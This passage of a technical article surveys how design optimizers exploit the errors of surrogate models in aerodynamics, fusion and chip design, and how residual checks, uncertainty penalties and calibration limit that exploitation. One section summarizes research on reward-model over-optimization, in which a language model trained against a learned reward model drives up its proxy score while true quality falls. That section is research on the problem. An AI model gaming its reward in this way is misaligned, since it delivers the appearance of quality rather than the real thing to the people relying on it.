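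Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*, show how flexible descriptions of a shape make this worse. They used gradient descent to remove 70 per cent of the volume of chairs generated by neural networks, which turn a list of numbers into a shape. When the list had 256 numbers, plain gradient descent gave results not much worse than more careful methods. With a more expressive network and 2,048 numbers, a standard measure of how far the results differ from real chairs rose from 47 to 88. They calculated volume directly from the shape, without a performance surrogate, so the results got worse only because the search left the region of sensible chairs.

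### How large the gap can be

Let x̂ be the design with the highest predicted score and x* the one that the solver would rank best. The disappointment when engineers run the solver on x̂ is

s(x̂) − h(x̂) = e(x̂)

There is also a loss from having missed x*. Substituting h = s − e gives

h(x*) − h(x̂) = [s(x*) − s(x̂)] + e(x̂) − e(x*) ≤ e(x̂) − e(x*)

because x̂ has the highest predicted score, so the bracket can't be positive. If the error never exceeds ε in either direction anywhere the search can go, the loss is at most 2ε. An average error over test designs bounds neither quantity, since both depend on the error at particular designs that the search picked out. A fairer test set would contain designs that optimizers actually visited, as a benchmark of transonic airfoils does.

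The predicted score rose by 0.78 from the first WingBench wing to the second, but the CFD score fell by 0.30, so the apparent improvement was entirely prediction error.

Many design problems specify a target response instead of a score to maximize. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren (2025), in *Deep Physics Prior for First Order Inverse Optimization*, derive the gap for this case. For a design a, a target u* and a surrogate error Δ = h(a) − s(a),

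‖h(a) − u*‖² = ‖s(a) − u*‖² + 2⟨s(a) − u*, Δ⟩ + ‖Δ‖²

The left side is the true miss, and the first term on the right is the predicted miss. If the optimizer finds a design that the surrogate predicts will match the target perfectly, the first two terms on the right vanish. The true miss then equals the surrogate error, so a perfect predicted match is no evidence that the design is good.

### Measured cases

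The three NVIDIA researchers tested this on water seeping through porous ground. They used a Fourier neural operator, trained on 6,000 examples, to find a pattern of permeability that produces a given pressure field. Permeability varies continuously in one dataset and takes only two values in the other. The table gives the relative error in pressure.

| Method | Continuous | Two values |
|---|---|---|
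| Gradient search from a random start | 0.876 | 0.052 |
| Gradient search from a generative model's guess | 0.134 | 0.013 |
| Generative model's guess alone | 0.037 | 0.035 |
| Slow statistical sampling with the surrogate | 0.038 | 0.011 |
| Gradient search restricted by a generative model | 0.023 | 0.011 |

With continuous permeability, the search from a random start failed badly. Its largest error at any point was 757, compared with 0.236 for the restricted search. Starting from a good guess did not help, since following the surrogate's gradient apparently raised the error from 0.037 to 0.134. On the two-valued data, the same procedure reduced the error from 0.035 to 0.013. Optimizing against a surrogate therefore does not always exploit its errors, and the size of the effect varies enormously between problems that look alike.

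Chip designers have met the problem too. In *HFORD*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe an "optimization illusion" in the design of inductors, the tiny metal coils in high-frequency circuits. The surrogate predicts that the coil found by the search will meet its target almost exactly, but a full electromagnetic simulation shows a large miss, even though the surrogate is accurate on held-out coils. In their illustration, the predicted and simulated curves have similar shapes, but the peak has shifted far enough to miss the target. They expect the illusion especially near the limits of performance. Most randomly sampled coil shapes perform in an ordinary way, so the surrogate has the fewest examples in the region the optimizer moves toward.

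Laser fusion provides a test that ends with a check in a real simulator. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a small pellet of fuel, and the result depends on how the laser's power varies over about three nanoseconds. For *Inverse Modeling for Laser Pulse Shape Design in Inertial Confinement Fusion* (2026), Luna Gutierrez, Gundecha and colleagues built a dataset of a million runs of a simulator called LILAC. Their surrogate predicts 12 outcomes of a pulse with an average error of 1.4 per cent. They then trained networks to generate pulses, using the surrogate's predictions as part of the training loss. They warn that such a generator may learn to produce pulses that score well only because the surrogate is wrong about them.

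The researchers took 60 pulses that already performed well and used two of the generators to seek versions with 10 per cent more energy yield without more laser energy. For each pulse, they drew 20 candidates and kept the one with the highest predicted yield, which had to meet the 10 per cent target. One of the generators was a diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines it. When simulated in LILAC, its pulses raised the yield by 17.7 per cent on average. However, 14 per cent of them, or about eight, would have been false accepts, because they missed the target after the surrogate had predicted they would meet it.

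The second generator, which builds a pulse one step at a time, raised the yield by only 2.8 per cent. If the surrogate predicted that all these pulses would meet the target, most of the predicted gain was error. This problem did not show up in an ordinary test, in which the researchers asked for outcomes like those in the dataset. There, the two generators missed by almost the same amount in LILAC, 2.07 per cent for the diffusion model and 2.01 per cent for the other.

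Luna Gutierrez and colleagues also checked whether pulses far from the training data had larger errors, and found a rank correlation of 0.35, which they consider mild. But they measured error as the difference between the target and the surrogate's own prediction. That difference is small for a pulse that exploits the surrogate, so this check can't rule out exploitation.

Seiler and colleagues optimized car designs until a surrogate predicted 30 per cent less drag, then simulated 20 designs per method in OpenFOAM, a CFD program. In the simulations, their own method reduced drag by 17.35 per cent. Part of the shortfall arose because the surrogate predicted only pressure drag, while the simulations also included friction.

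Several rival methods achieved larger real drag reductions of 19 to 21 per cent, but some of the resulting shapes were smooth blobs whose wheels had merged into the body. These designs exploited the objective as well as the surrogate, since the objective measured only drag and did not require the car to have wheels. Running the solver corrects the drag figure but does not test whether the car is usable.

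### The same effect in language models

AI developers know this problem as reward-model over-optimization. A reward model is a network trained to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use it as a fast substitute for human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured what happens when a language model optimizes against one. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones on its labels. As the optimization against a small model went on, that model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, levelled off and fell. When they picked the best of many answers, the large model's score closely followed

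score = d (α − βd)

where d measures how far the selected answers have moved from the language model's usual ones, and α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β, and further optimization makes the answers worse. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the effect.

Later work tested defences that also apply to surrogates. Coste and colleagues (2023) combined several reward models and penalized disagreement between them, which nearly eliminated the decline when picking the best of many answers. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduce exploitation but don't eliminate it, because the members share some errors. Kwa and colleagues (2024) showed that a penalty for moving away from the original model can fail if very large errors are common enough, though the curse is milder when errors are normally distributed.

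### Defences and what they give up

Engineers can limit a surrogate's overestimate by staying near well-tested designs. If the overestimate grows by at most g per unit of distance from such a design, it can grow by at most gr within a distance r. However, reducing r also limits the possible improvement. Designs with similar variables can also have different physics. For example, the flow over a wing may be attached at an angle of attack of 12 degrees but separated at 14.

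**Penalizing uncertainty.** The optimizer can maximize s − κσ, where σ is the surrogate's uncertainty estimate and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Because the search picks out extreme errors, a penalty that is ample for one random wing is too small for the best-looking of many. In the example with 100 unfamiliar wings, the best-looking one appeared 12.5 per cent better than it was, with a σ of 5 per cent. A penalty of 2σ leaves it with an apparent advantage of 2.5 per cent, still ahead of the best-looking familiar wing at 1.9 per cent. A penalty of 3σ puts the familiar wing ahead.

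The penalty also works only if σ is accurate. An optimizer will move towards designs where σ is too small, just as it moves towards designs where s is too high. The ensemble's error on the imaginary stalled wing was 44 times σ, so no reasonable κ would have ruled that wing out.

**Conservative objective models.** Trabucco and colleagues (2021) changed the surrogate itself. During training, they ran a gradient search on it to find designs with high predicted scores, then trained it to lower those scores relative to the scores of known designs:

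loss = error on known designs + α × (average score of found designs − average score of known designs)

This doesn't need a separate estimate of uncertainty, but the second term lowers the predicted scores of good unfamiliar designs as well as bad ones. The scores are also no longer plain estimates of performance, which makes them harder to compare with a fixed requirement.

**Validity limits along the flight path.** In *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control*, Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed a small glider's wing and steering together. They used NeuralFoil, a surrogate that gives each prediction a confidence between 0 and 1, and required a confidence of at least 0.6 only near the speeds and angles that occur on the glider's own flight path. Requiring it everywhere would reject good wings because of conditions they never fly in, and checking only a fixed list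 might miss conditions they do fly in.

For a short landing, removing the confidence limit lowered the predicted value of the objective function by 17 per cent, but confidence fell almost to zero. The optimizer produced a wing section whose thickness was 33 per cent of its length and whose upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil, the conventional program that supplied NeuralFoil's training data, failed to converge at 92 per cent of the conditions near the flight path, and the surrogate's median error at the rest was 13 per cent. With the limit, confidence stayed at 0.97 and the median error was 3.5 per cent. The limit excludes any wing that the surrogate can't predict confidently, including some that may be better. It also relies on the confidence score, which can be wrong.

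**Generative priors.** A generative model trained on realistic designs can keep the search among designs of that kind. Yang, Azizzadenesheli and Ren let the optimizer change only the random input to such a model, which then produces the permeability field. This gave the error of 0.023 in the table. They also prove a bound:

true miss ≤ best possible miss + L ε_G + 2 ε_F

Here ε_F is the largest surrogate error on any design the generative model can produce, ε_G is the distance from the ideal design to the nearest one the model can produce, and L is the most the surrogate's output can change per unit of distance. The prior helps because ε_F covers only realistic designs. The drawback is the middle term, which grows as the ideal design becomes stranger.

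Seiler and colleagues use a generative model to repair designs during the search. They repeat a cycle in which they take 20 gradient steps to reduce a car's predicted drag, blend the result with 20 per cent random noise to blur the artefacts, and use the generative model to turn it back into a plausible car. This took just over three minutes per car on average, compared with 53 seconds for plain gradient descent. The repair made the cars look much more realistic but reduced the surrogate's error only modestly. The average error in drag coefficient on the optimized cars was 0.041, compared with 0.045 to 0.061 for the other methods.

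The most direct defence is to run the solver on the winning design. That gives a score free of the surrogate's error, though not of the solver's own. If the score is disappointing, engineers can add it to the training data and search again. *HFORD* applies a similar idea before the search begins, choosing half of its training coils to fill gaps in the range of performance so that the surrogate has examples near the limits.

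*Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design* describes a full loop of optimization, checking and retraining for cars. The optimizer could reshape only a few small regions, such as the edge of the bonnet and the rear spoiler. If the best design it found lay further from the centre of the training data than 60 per cent of the training cars, the system ran CFD on it. If the CFD result differed from the surrogate's prediction by more than 2.5 per cent, or showed no improvement, the system simulated more cars near that design, retrained the surrogate and restarted the search.

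| Car | Predicted drag reduction | Drag reduction in CFD |
|---|---|---|
| Minivan | 9.6% | 10.5% |
| Saloon | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Sport utility vehicle (SUV) | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| SUV after retraining | 6.8% | 8.0% |

Only the first search on the SUV noticeably overestimated the improvement. The small permitted changes and the 150 CFD runs on variants of each car probably helped limit overestimation. Networks also tend to underpredict extremes, as many AI weather models do with record heat, and this can offset the optimizer's curse. Retraining the surrogate for the SUV's second search nearly doubled the real improvement, so the surrogate's earlier errors had hidden a better design as well as inflated the first result.

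This defence requires solver runs, and it can't score a design that the solver fails to process. It also relies on the distance measure to trigger a check. The minivan and the saloon were close enough to the data for the system to accept them without CFD, and the researchers simulated them only to report the results.

### Whether the defences exclude novel designs

Nearly all these defences favour designs that resemble known ones, so they may exclude novel ones. For example, a generative model trained on ordinary cars will tend to restore a missing wheel, which is useful, but it will presumably also tend to add door mirrors to a car that uses cameras instead, because it has learned only what cars usually look like.

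In the fusion work, Luna Gutierrez and colleagues varied how strongly training rewarded a good predicted outcome compared with similarity to a known pulse. As they raised the weight on the outcome from 0 to 0.8, a measure of the pulses' variety rose from 0.13 to 0.66, but the pulses matched the known ones less well. With no weight on similarity, the model failed to learn physically viable pulses. In a test on unfamiliar fuel pellets, the generated pulses were on average slightly closer to the training data than real held-out pulses were.

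But a design can stay within a surrogate's reliable range and still be much better than its predecessors. The same diffusion model improved the yield of already good pulses by 17.7 per cent, under a further rule that kept each new pulse similar to its starting point. With their confidence limit in force, Affinita and colleagues increased the average glide from 24 to 60 metres, according to XFoil. The wing for gliding became about half as thick as the one they started from, and the wing for short landings nearly twice as thick. An engineer would probably call both unusual for a small glider, but the surrogate could make the predictions they required.

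For a design well outside that range, such as a wing that splits in two, the objection is correct as long as the surrogate stays fixed. But removing the defences wouldn't help much, because the surrogate's score for such a wing is nearly worthless. The designer would get more strange wings, with no way to tell the good ones from the bad. Excluding a wing means only that the surrogate can't score it reliably, not that the wing is bad.

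Engineers can avoid that mistake by using uncertainty differently at different stages. When choosing which designs to simulate, they can add a bonus for uncertainty, as Bayesian optimization often does, so that some solver runs test promising but unfamiliar designs. They can instead subtract a penalty for uncertainty when accepting designs on the surrogate's score alone.

The car study gives an idea of how much CFD it takes to extend a surrogate to an unfamiliar design. For a saloon unlike those in the training data, the surrogate's average drag error was 14.9 per cent, and it ranked pairs of variants correctly only 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The researchers ran CFD on 150 variants of the new car and trained the surrogate further on 120 of them. The error fell to 1.8 per cent and correct rankings rose to 92 per cent. The search then found a version with 7.4 per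 cent less drag in CFD, slightly better than the surrogate had predicted. Judging one unfamiliar car takes a single CFD run, so nearly all of the 150 runs were for finding a better version of it.

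## Checking a surrogate's answer against the governing equations

Engineers can also test a surrogate's prediction without running the solver to the end. A solver has to find a flow that satisfies the equations, which usually takes thousands of steps. If a surrogate has predicted the complete flow, a program can substitute it into the equations and measure how far they are from balancing, which takes about as much work as one solver step.

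In *Reliable and efficient steady CFD from surrogate predictions through Newton–Krylov correction*, Lei, Tang and colleagues (2026) report that solving the equations for one difficult wing section took a conventional method 12,883 steps and about seven and a half minutes, even starting from a surrogate's prediction. In *NeuroForge*, Jabbary and Ghanavati (2026) report that a check took about a thousandth of a second on one processor core, while the original simulation took about 25 minutes on 16 cores, though the check used a coarser grid.

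Checking a predicted flow against its governing equations resembles checking a finished Sudoku, Jason Wei's example of a task that is easier to verify than to solve. But a predicted flow never satisfies its equations exactly, so the check gives a residual, which measures how far the flow is from satisfying them, instead of a yes or no. Engineers have to decide how small the residual must be.

### What the residual measures

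Mass, momentum and energy have to balance in every cell of the solver's mesh. Suppose a predicted flow carries 12 grams of air per second into a cell and 11 grams out. In a steady flow air can't accumulate in the cell, so the prediction violates conservation of mass by 1 gram per second. Similarly, the rate at which the air's momentum changes as it passes through the cell must equal the force on it from pressure and friction.

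The residual, R(U), is the list of all these imbalances, where U is the list of all the predicted values. The mesh that Lei and colleagues used for wing sections has 25,536 cells, with five quantities in each (density, two components of velocity, pressure and a turbulence variable), so U has 127,680 entries. The exact solution of the solver's discretized equations, U*, satisfies R(U*) = 0. To compare different cases, they used the ratio

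r(U) = ‖R(U)‖ / ‖R(U₀)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares and U₀ is the uniform flow from which a solver would normally start. They counted a flow as solved when r was at most 10⁻⁸.

A surrogate that outputs only a drag figure can't be checked this way, because it provides no flow to substitute into the equations, and very different flows can have the same drag. Pressure and friction on the surface aren't enough either, since the equations link each cell to its neighbours in the surrounding air. Checking the residual also requires a mesh or grid around the new shape. If engineers use the solver's mesh, they avoid the long calculation but still have to generate the mesh, the step that caused about two thirds of the failed CFD requests in WingBench.

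### Why a small residual can hide a large error

Suppose the equations are linear, Au = b, and the surrogate predicts û. The residual is b − Aû, and the error is A⁻¹(b − Aû). Computing the error exactly would take as much work as solving the equations, but there is a standard bound:

‖u − û‖ / ‖u‖ ≤ κ × ‖b − Aû‖ / ‖b‖

Here κ is the condition number of A, the largest factor by which the system can magnify a relative residual into a relative error. If κ is a million, a relative residual of one part in 10,000 only limits the relative error to 10,000 per cent, which is useless. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent takes a relative residual of one part in 100 million.

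Two equations are enough to show this:

x = 1
0.000001 y = 0

The solution is x = 1, y = 0. The guesses x = 1, y = 100 and x = 1.0001, y = 0 both have residuals of size 0.0001, but the first has an error of 10,000 per cent and the second only 0.01 per cent. The size of the residual therefore doesn't show how accurate a guess is.

The equations of fluid flow are nonlinear, but near a solution they behave approximately like a linear system, so the same problem arises. Finer meshes often make it worse. In a simple diffusion problem, halving the cell size roughly quadruples the condition number.

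A residual can also be small because the program evaluated it in too few places. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the correct answer is zero everywhere, but the predicted function is zero only at the sampled points and rises steeply to 1 between them. The residual at the sampled points is zero, yet the largest error is 1 however many points the program samples. The paper also proves that if the slope of the prediction stays below a fixed limit, driving the residual to zero on ever more points drives the error to zero too.

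The third problem is that the check may use different equations from the solver. Jabbary and Ghanavati tested surrogates on AirfRANS, a dataset of about 1,000 simulated flows around two-dimensional wing sections. They computed residuals on a regular 128-by-128 grid, which was too coarse to resolve the thin layer of slow air next to the wing. On this grid, the solver's own flows had an average residual of 0.19. A uniform flow, calculated as if the wing were not there, had a residual of exactly zero because the check left out the condition that air at the surface must be at rest. Adding a penalty for breaking that condition did not solve the problem. The check also can't detect an error that shifts the pressure by the same amount everywhere, since the equations include only differences in pressure.

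### Residuals as a warning

Even this imperfect residual was good at identifying bad predictions. Jabbary and Ghanavati used it to pick out the 10 per cent of 200 test flows with the largest errors, and it had an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 would be chance. The spread of a five-network ensemble had an AUROC of 0.89, and the two combined had 0.91. Discarding the 10 per cent of predictions with the largest residuals reduced the average error of the rest by about two thirds as much as discarding those with the largest true errors would have. Using the combined score instead achieved 91 per cent of the possible reduction, but running five networks took about ten seconds per flow.

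The warning was less reliable for a weaker surrogate at angles of attack outside its training range, where the rank correlation between residual and error was only 0.31. The correlation rose to 0.75 after a second network corrected the predictions. A change of shape had a clearer effect. When Jabbary and Ghanavati used a surrogate trained on wing sections to predict the flow around a cylinder, the residual far from the body was about seven times as large as for wing sections, after adjusting for speed. One cylinder test is weak evidence, but a change of shape is the kind of novelty that matters most for unusual designs.

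On the coarse grid, it would be a mistake to repair a prediction by adjusting it until its residual falls. The solver's own flow has a substantial residual on this grid, so a lower residual can mean a worse prediction. Over 15 rounds of correction by a network trained on solver results, the error in one velocity component fell by about a third while the residual rose from 0.11 to 0.62.

A more modest use of the residual worked better. Jabbary and Ghanavati accepted a correction only if it did not raise the residual. If it did, they halved the correction, up to four times. The accepted corrections reduced the true error in 89 per cent of cases, by a median of 5.8 per cent.

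### Newton–Krylov correction

Lei and colleagues at Tsinghua University avoided the coarse-grid problem by using the solver's own residual, computed on the solver's mesh. They gave the solver the surrogate's prediction as a starting guess and used Newton's method to finish the calculation.

For an equation with one unknown, such as x² − 2 = 0, Newton's method divides the residual at a guess by the slope there and subtracts the result from the guess. A guess of 1.5 has a residual of 0.25 and a slope of 3, so the next guess is 1.4167, with a residual of 0.007. Another step gives 1.41422, with a residual of 0.000006. Near the answer, each step reduces the residual by a large factor. But a guess of 0.01 leads to about 100, because the slope there is almost flat. In a flow simulation, a bad guess can make the method stall or diverge.

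With 127,680 unknowns, the slope becomes a matrix called the Jacobian, J, which describes how every imbalance changes with every unknown. Written out in full, it would have 16 billion entries. The Newton–Krylov method never writes it out. Each update has four steps:

1. Compute the residual R(U) of the current flow.
2. Find the effect of J on a trial change v by making a tiny change and recomputing the residual: Jv ≈ [R(U + εv) − R(U)] / ε.
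3. Repeat this for a sequence of trial changes, each built from the previous result, and combine them into a correction ΔU that nearly satisfies J ΔU = −R(U). The space of these combinations is a Krylov space.
4. Replace U with U + λ ΔU, where the solver may choose λ below 1 to avoid overshooting, and check the new residual.

The method stops when r reaches 10⁻⁸ or the allowed updates run out.

On the difficult wing section, Newton–Krylov finished in 14 updates and 5.6 seconds when started from the surrogate's prediction. It failed when started from a uniform flow or from a flow produced by 80 conventional solver steps, even though the second flow had a smaller residual than the surrogate's prediction (0.015 compared with 0.034). The surrogate had apparently put the large features of the flow in the right places, which mattered more than the size of the residual.

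### The Tsinghua benchmark

Lei and colleagues tested the method on a benchmark of 20,052 flows around 3,409 wing sections taken from optimization runs, at six speeds between 71 and 76 per cent of the speed of sound. Their training and validation data had 99,569 flows around 28,589 sections. They measured how unfamiliar each shape was by its average distance from the five nearest training shapes. By this measure, 98.1 per cent of the benchmark shapes lay beyond the 95th percentile of the training shapes. The speeds and angles were all within the training range, so the benchmark tests new shapes but not new flow conditions.

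The table shows results before and after up to 15 updates for the better of two surrogates, which builds its prediction in five passes.

| Measure | Stage | Mean | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual ratio, r | Before | 1.7 × 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 3.3 × 10⁻³ |
| | After | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Drag error (counts of 0.0001) | Before | 14.8 | 7.5 | 28.5 |
| | After | 2.9 | 0.001 | 0.014 |
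| Mean squared error of the flow | Before | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| | After | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The median residual fell by a factor of more than ten million, and the median drag error became negligible. But the mean error of the flow only halved, and the mean drag error was still 2.9 counts. In 90 per cent of the cases the drag error was 0.014 counts or less, so the method gave essentially the solver's answer. Almost all of the mean drag error therefore comes from the remaining tenth, some of which were still badly wrong. Their average error must be about 29 counts, twice the average before correction.

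If the residual flags those bad cases, engineers can send them to the full solver and lose only some computing time. Otherwise, some will become false accepts. At least 90 per cent of cases met the threshold of 10⁻⁸, but the mean residual was about 160 times the threshold, so some did not. The cases that missed it could be the ones with large errors, but Lei and colleagues don't report errors separately for cases that met the threshold and cases that didn't.

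One result suggests that the two groups don't match perfectly. In a variant of the method, Lei and colleagues ran up to two of the 15 updates before the surrogate's final pass. This reduced the 95th percentile of the residual by two thirds, but the mean lift error stayed at 0.00388. If unfinished corrections caused most of the lift error, it should probably have fallen too. Some cases may instead have converged to a different steady flow from the reference simulation, since the equations for flow near the speed of sound can have more than one solution. Either flow would pass a residual check. The published averages can't show which explanation is right, but a table of errors for only the cases that met the threshold would.

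### Correction during a design search

Lei and colleagues then used the method inside a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters good designs to make new ones. The algorithm searched for low-drag versions of two standard wing sections. It ran for 50 generations of 32 candidates and evaluated each candidate at three flight speeds. To save time, they limited each correction to six updates.

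With the surrogate alone, the predicted drag of the final designs differed from a full CFD calculation by 11.8 counts for one section and 10.0 for the other. With correction, the differences were 1.7 and 0.4 counts. One generation took 70 seconds, compared with 1,080 for CFD, a 15.5-fold speed-up.

The median benchmark case needed 9 to 11 updates to reach the threshold, so with a limit of six, many of the scores behind that figure probably came from flows that had not converged. The CFD runs they were timed against had converged, so the comparison isn't at equal accuracy. Both methods used 72 processor cores, but the corrected method also used a graphics processor.

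The speed-up also leaves out the computation needed to generate the training data. If each candidate needs one solver run per speed, a search replaces about 4,800 runs, so it would take more than 20 searches to save as many runs as there are flows in the dataset (99,569).

The method also worked in three dimensions. On 48 flows around flying wings whose outlines lay outside the training range, 15 updates reduced the median residual ratio from 0.013 to 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. All these wings used the same arrangement of 13 mesh blocks. Lei and colleagues tested only steady flows with a fixed mesh layout and left out benchmark cases whose reference simulations failed quality criteria, so the results don't show how the method would handle a wing that splits in two, or a design that the solver itself can't simulate well. Lei and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other kinds of mesh, but haven't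 tested this.

### Turning a residual into an error estimate

If engineers don't want to finish the solver's calculation, they need another way to get from the residual to the error. For some equations, a strict bound is possible. Consider the steady temperature u of a heated rod of length L, which satisfies −u″ = a, where a is the heat supplied. If the residual is never larger than ε, the error also satisfies an equation of this form, with a heat source no larger than ε. The largest possible error is then

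error ≤ εL²/8 + δ

where δ is the largest error at the ends of the rod.

*Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (Hsiang, George and Anandkumar, 2026) introduces a way to compute such bounds for neural operators. The method bounds the residual everywhere, including between grid points, which rules out the hidden spikes in Mukherjee and colleagues' example. For the rod equation with a length of 1, the residual was at most 0.11. The resulting error bound was 0.016, which is about five times the actual error of 0.003 but still useful.

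The same approach failed on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a single frequency. The error bound was 18.03, but the actual error was 0.0007. Hsiang and colleagues had bounded the residual tightly, so nearly all the excess came from converting the residual bound into an error bound. Close to a resonance, a small imbalance can produce a huge wave, and the bound has to cover that case. The network for this equation was more accurate than the one for the rod, even though its residual was more than twice as large.

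To estimate the error in a single quantity, such as drag, Jabbary and Ghanavati point to a classical method that weights each imbalance by its effect on that quantity. If g describes how drag changes with each entry of U, the method first solves Jᵀψ = g for the weights ψ. Then

true drag − predicted drag ≈ −ψᵀR(U)

where "true" means the solver's answer. Solving for ψ takes much more work than computing the residual, but it can show that a large imbalance far behind a wing barely matters, or that a small one at the leading edge does. The estimate is only reliable when the prediction is already fairly close to the solution.

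A related bound applies to a design found by optimizing against a surrogate. In *Shape Derivative-Informed Neural Operators with Application to Risk-Averse Shape Optimization*, Gong, Luo and colleagues (2026) consider objectives that curve upwards by at least μ in every direction, like a bowl. The surrogate's gradient is zero at its best design, so the distance from there to the true best design is at most the surrogate's gradient error at that point divided by μ. Gong, Luo and colleagues therefore train the surrogate to match the solver's derivatives as well as its values. Real design problems often have many local minima, and then the bound gives little information about whether the optimizer found the best one.

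### Conformal intervals based on residuals

Conformal prediction normally needs solver results to measure a surrogate's errors. *Calibrated Physics-Informed Uncertainty Quantification* (Gopakumar, Gray and colleagues, 2025) uses residuals instead, so calibration needs no solver results. The method runs the surrogate on many inputs, computes the residual of each prediction and sets a threshold that, for example, 90 per cent of the residuals fall within. A prediction whose residual exceeds the threshold goes to the solver. With several equations, engineers can set a threshold for each, and a prediction that exceeds the thresholds for both mass and momentum conservation is an obvious one to reject.

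They applied this to two surrogates for fusion reactors, one of which predicts the movement of hot plasma about a million times faster than the conventional solver. Because the calibration doesn't need solver results, it takes little computation even over a wide range of plasma conditions.

The weakness of the 90 per cent guarantee is that it applies to residuals, not to errors in temperature or velocity. Gopakumar and colleagues acknowledge this and say that converting the guarantee to physical quantities would be difficult. The threshold comes from the surrogate's own predictions, so even a terrible surrogate would have about 90 per cent of them accepted. A poor surrogate does get a higher threshold, which engineers could notice if they had a better surrogate for comparison.

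*Physics-Informed Conformal Prediction* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence. It uses solver results to calibrate the interval and widens it for predictions with large residuals:

interval = prediction ± q (1 + λ|R|)

Here R is the residual, q comes from calibration and λ sets how much the residual matters. According to the paper, a submitted version was withdrawn because a theorem about chains of surrogates was false. Under the theorem, coverage would hold if each surrogate in the chain passed on values with the right overall distribution. But suppose the correct values are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the first surrogate turns each x into 3 − x. The distribution is unchanged, yet almost every value is wrong, and the final intervals can miss the truth every time.

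### Where the check is missing

All these methods require equations that a program can evaluate for the prediction, and many surrogates for turbulent flow don't meet that condition. Surrogates trained on DrivAerML, for example, predict the average flow, although the simulations they learn from follow large eddies through time. The equations hold for the flow at each moment, but not for its average. If the air speed at a point alternates between 8 and 12 metres per second, the square of the average is 100, but the average of the squares is 104. The momentum equation depends on the second number, which can't be calculated from the average flow. Engineers can estimate the difference with a turbulence model, but then they are checking the prediction against that model's assumptions.

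A surrogate that predicts how the flow changes over time can be checked at each step. Hsiang and colleagues did this for a simple chaotic equation and found that the residual jumped from about 10 to about 100,000 when the prediction broke down. But small errors grow exponentially in a chaotic system, so a bound on the error soon becomes too large to be useful. For drag, engineers need the average over a long period, not the exact position of each eddy, and a small residual at each step doesn't guarantee that the average is right.

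Fracture is also difficult because the forces in a cracked part may balance for several different crack paths, and tiny flaws in the metal can decide which one occurs. A program needs a further rule for when a crack grows and in which direction. Without a reliable rule, a small residual shows only that a predicted crack is possible.

If nobody knows how a material responds to load, engineers can check only part of a surrogate's prediction. Suppose a bar with a cross-section of 100 square millimetres carries a pull of 1,000 newtons. The average stress must be 10 megapascals whatever the bar is made of, so a program can reject a prediction of 12 megapascals. But the amount the bar stretches depends on the material's stiffness, so someone has to pull on a sample and measure it to check the predicted stretch.

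## From the simulator to the physical object

Even a surrogate that matched its solver on every possible wing would repeat the solver's errors. More simulations from the same solver won't reduce these errors, and a residual check won't reveal a flaw in the equations, because it tests the prediction against those same equations. Finding out how far a simulation is from reality requires measuring a physical object.

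The difference between simulation and experiment can be large near stall. At the fourth High-Lift Prediction Workshop of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics in 2022, groups computed the flow over a model airliner with its flaps and slats extended and compared the results with wind-tunnel measurements. Near maximum lift, many of the solvers that average over turbulence predicted large areas of separated flow on the outer wing that did not appear in the tunnel. Solvers that follow the larger eddies through time generally did better. A surrogate trained on the averaging solvers would learn to predict the same false separation, but it could still score very well on held-out simulations because they contain the same error.

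### Learning the discrepancy from experiments

The standard statistical treatment of this problem comes from Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*. They write a measurement as

z(x) = ρ η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

Here x describes the design and its operating conditions, z is the measurement and η is the solver's result. The solver has adjustable settings, such as the constants in a turbulence model, and θ is their best value. The factor ρ scales the solver's result up or down, δ is the model discrepancy and ε is the measurement noise. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a textbook chapter on the method, leaves out the scale factor, so the discrepancy has to absorb the whole difference. ("Calibration" in this literature means finding θ, not correcting error bars.)

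If the solver is slow, a surrogate can replace η. *Combining Field Data and Computer Simulations for Calibration and Prediction* follows Kennedy and O'Hagan closely and accounts separately for uncertainty in the solver's inputs, uncertainty from the limited number of simulation runs, and the discrepancy.

Kennedy and O'Hagan model δ as a Gaussian process, so similar designs get similar discrepancies. Suppose a wind tunnel gives a lift coefficient 0.10 below the solver's for one wing, and that the engineers expected discrepancies of about 0.10 in either direction before the test. With negligible noise, and the same kernel that Tangsali and colleagues used, the single test has these consequences for other wings:

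| Distance from the tested wing, in length scales | Correction to the solver's lift coefficient | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.083 | 0.056 |
| 1 | −0.052 | 0.085 |
| 2 | −0.014 | 0.099 |
| Very far | 0 | 0.100 |

For a wing unlike any that was tested, the correction is zero because testing gave no information about it. An engineer could easily mistake the zero for evidence that the solver is right about that wing. The uncertainty also returns to 0.10, the engineers' own guess, which may be far too low if the new wing stalls in a way that no tested wing did.

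The settings and the discrepancy are also hard to tell apart. Suppose the measurements are exactly 2x and the solver computes θx. A setting of θ = 2 with no discrepancy fits perfectly, but so does θ = 1.5 with a discrepancy of 0.5x. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) notes that the method can produce unreasonable settings for this reason, but that its predictions of the physical response are more robust. In the example, both fits predict 2x wherever there are data, even though their settings differ.

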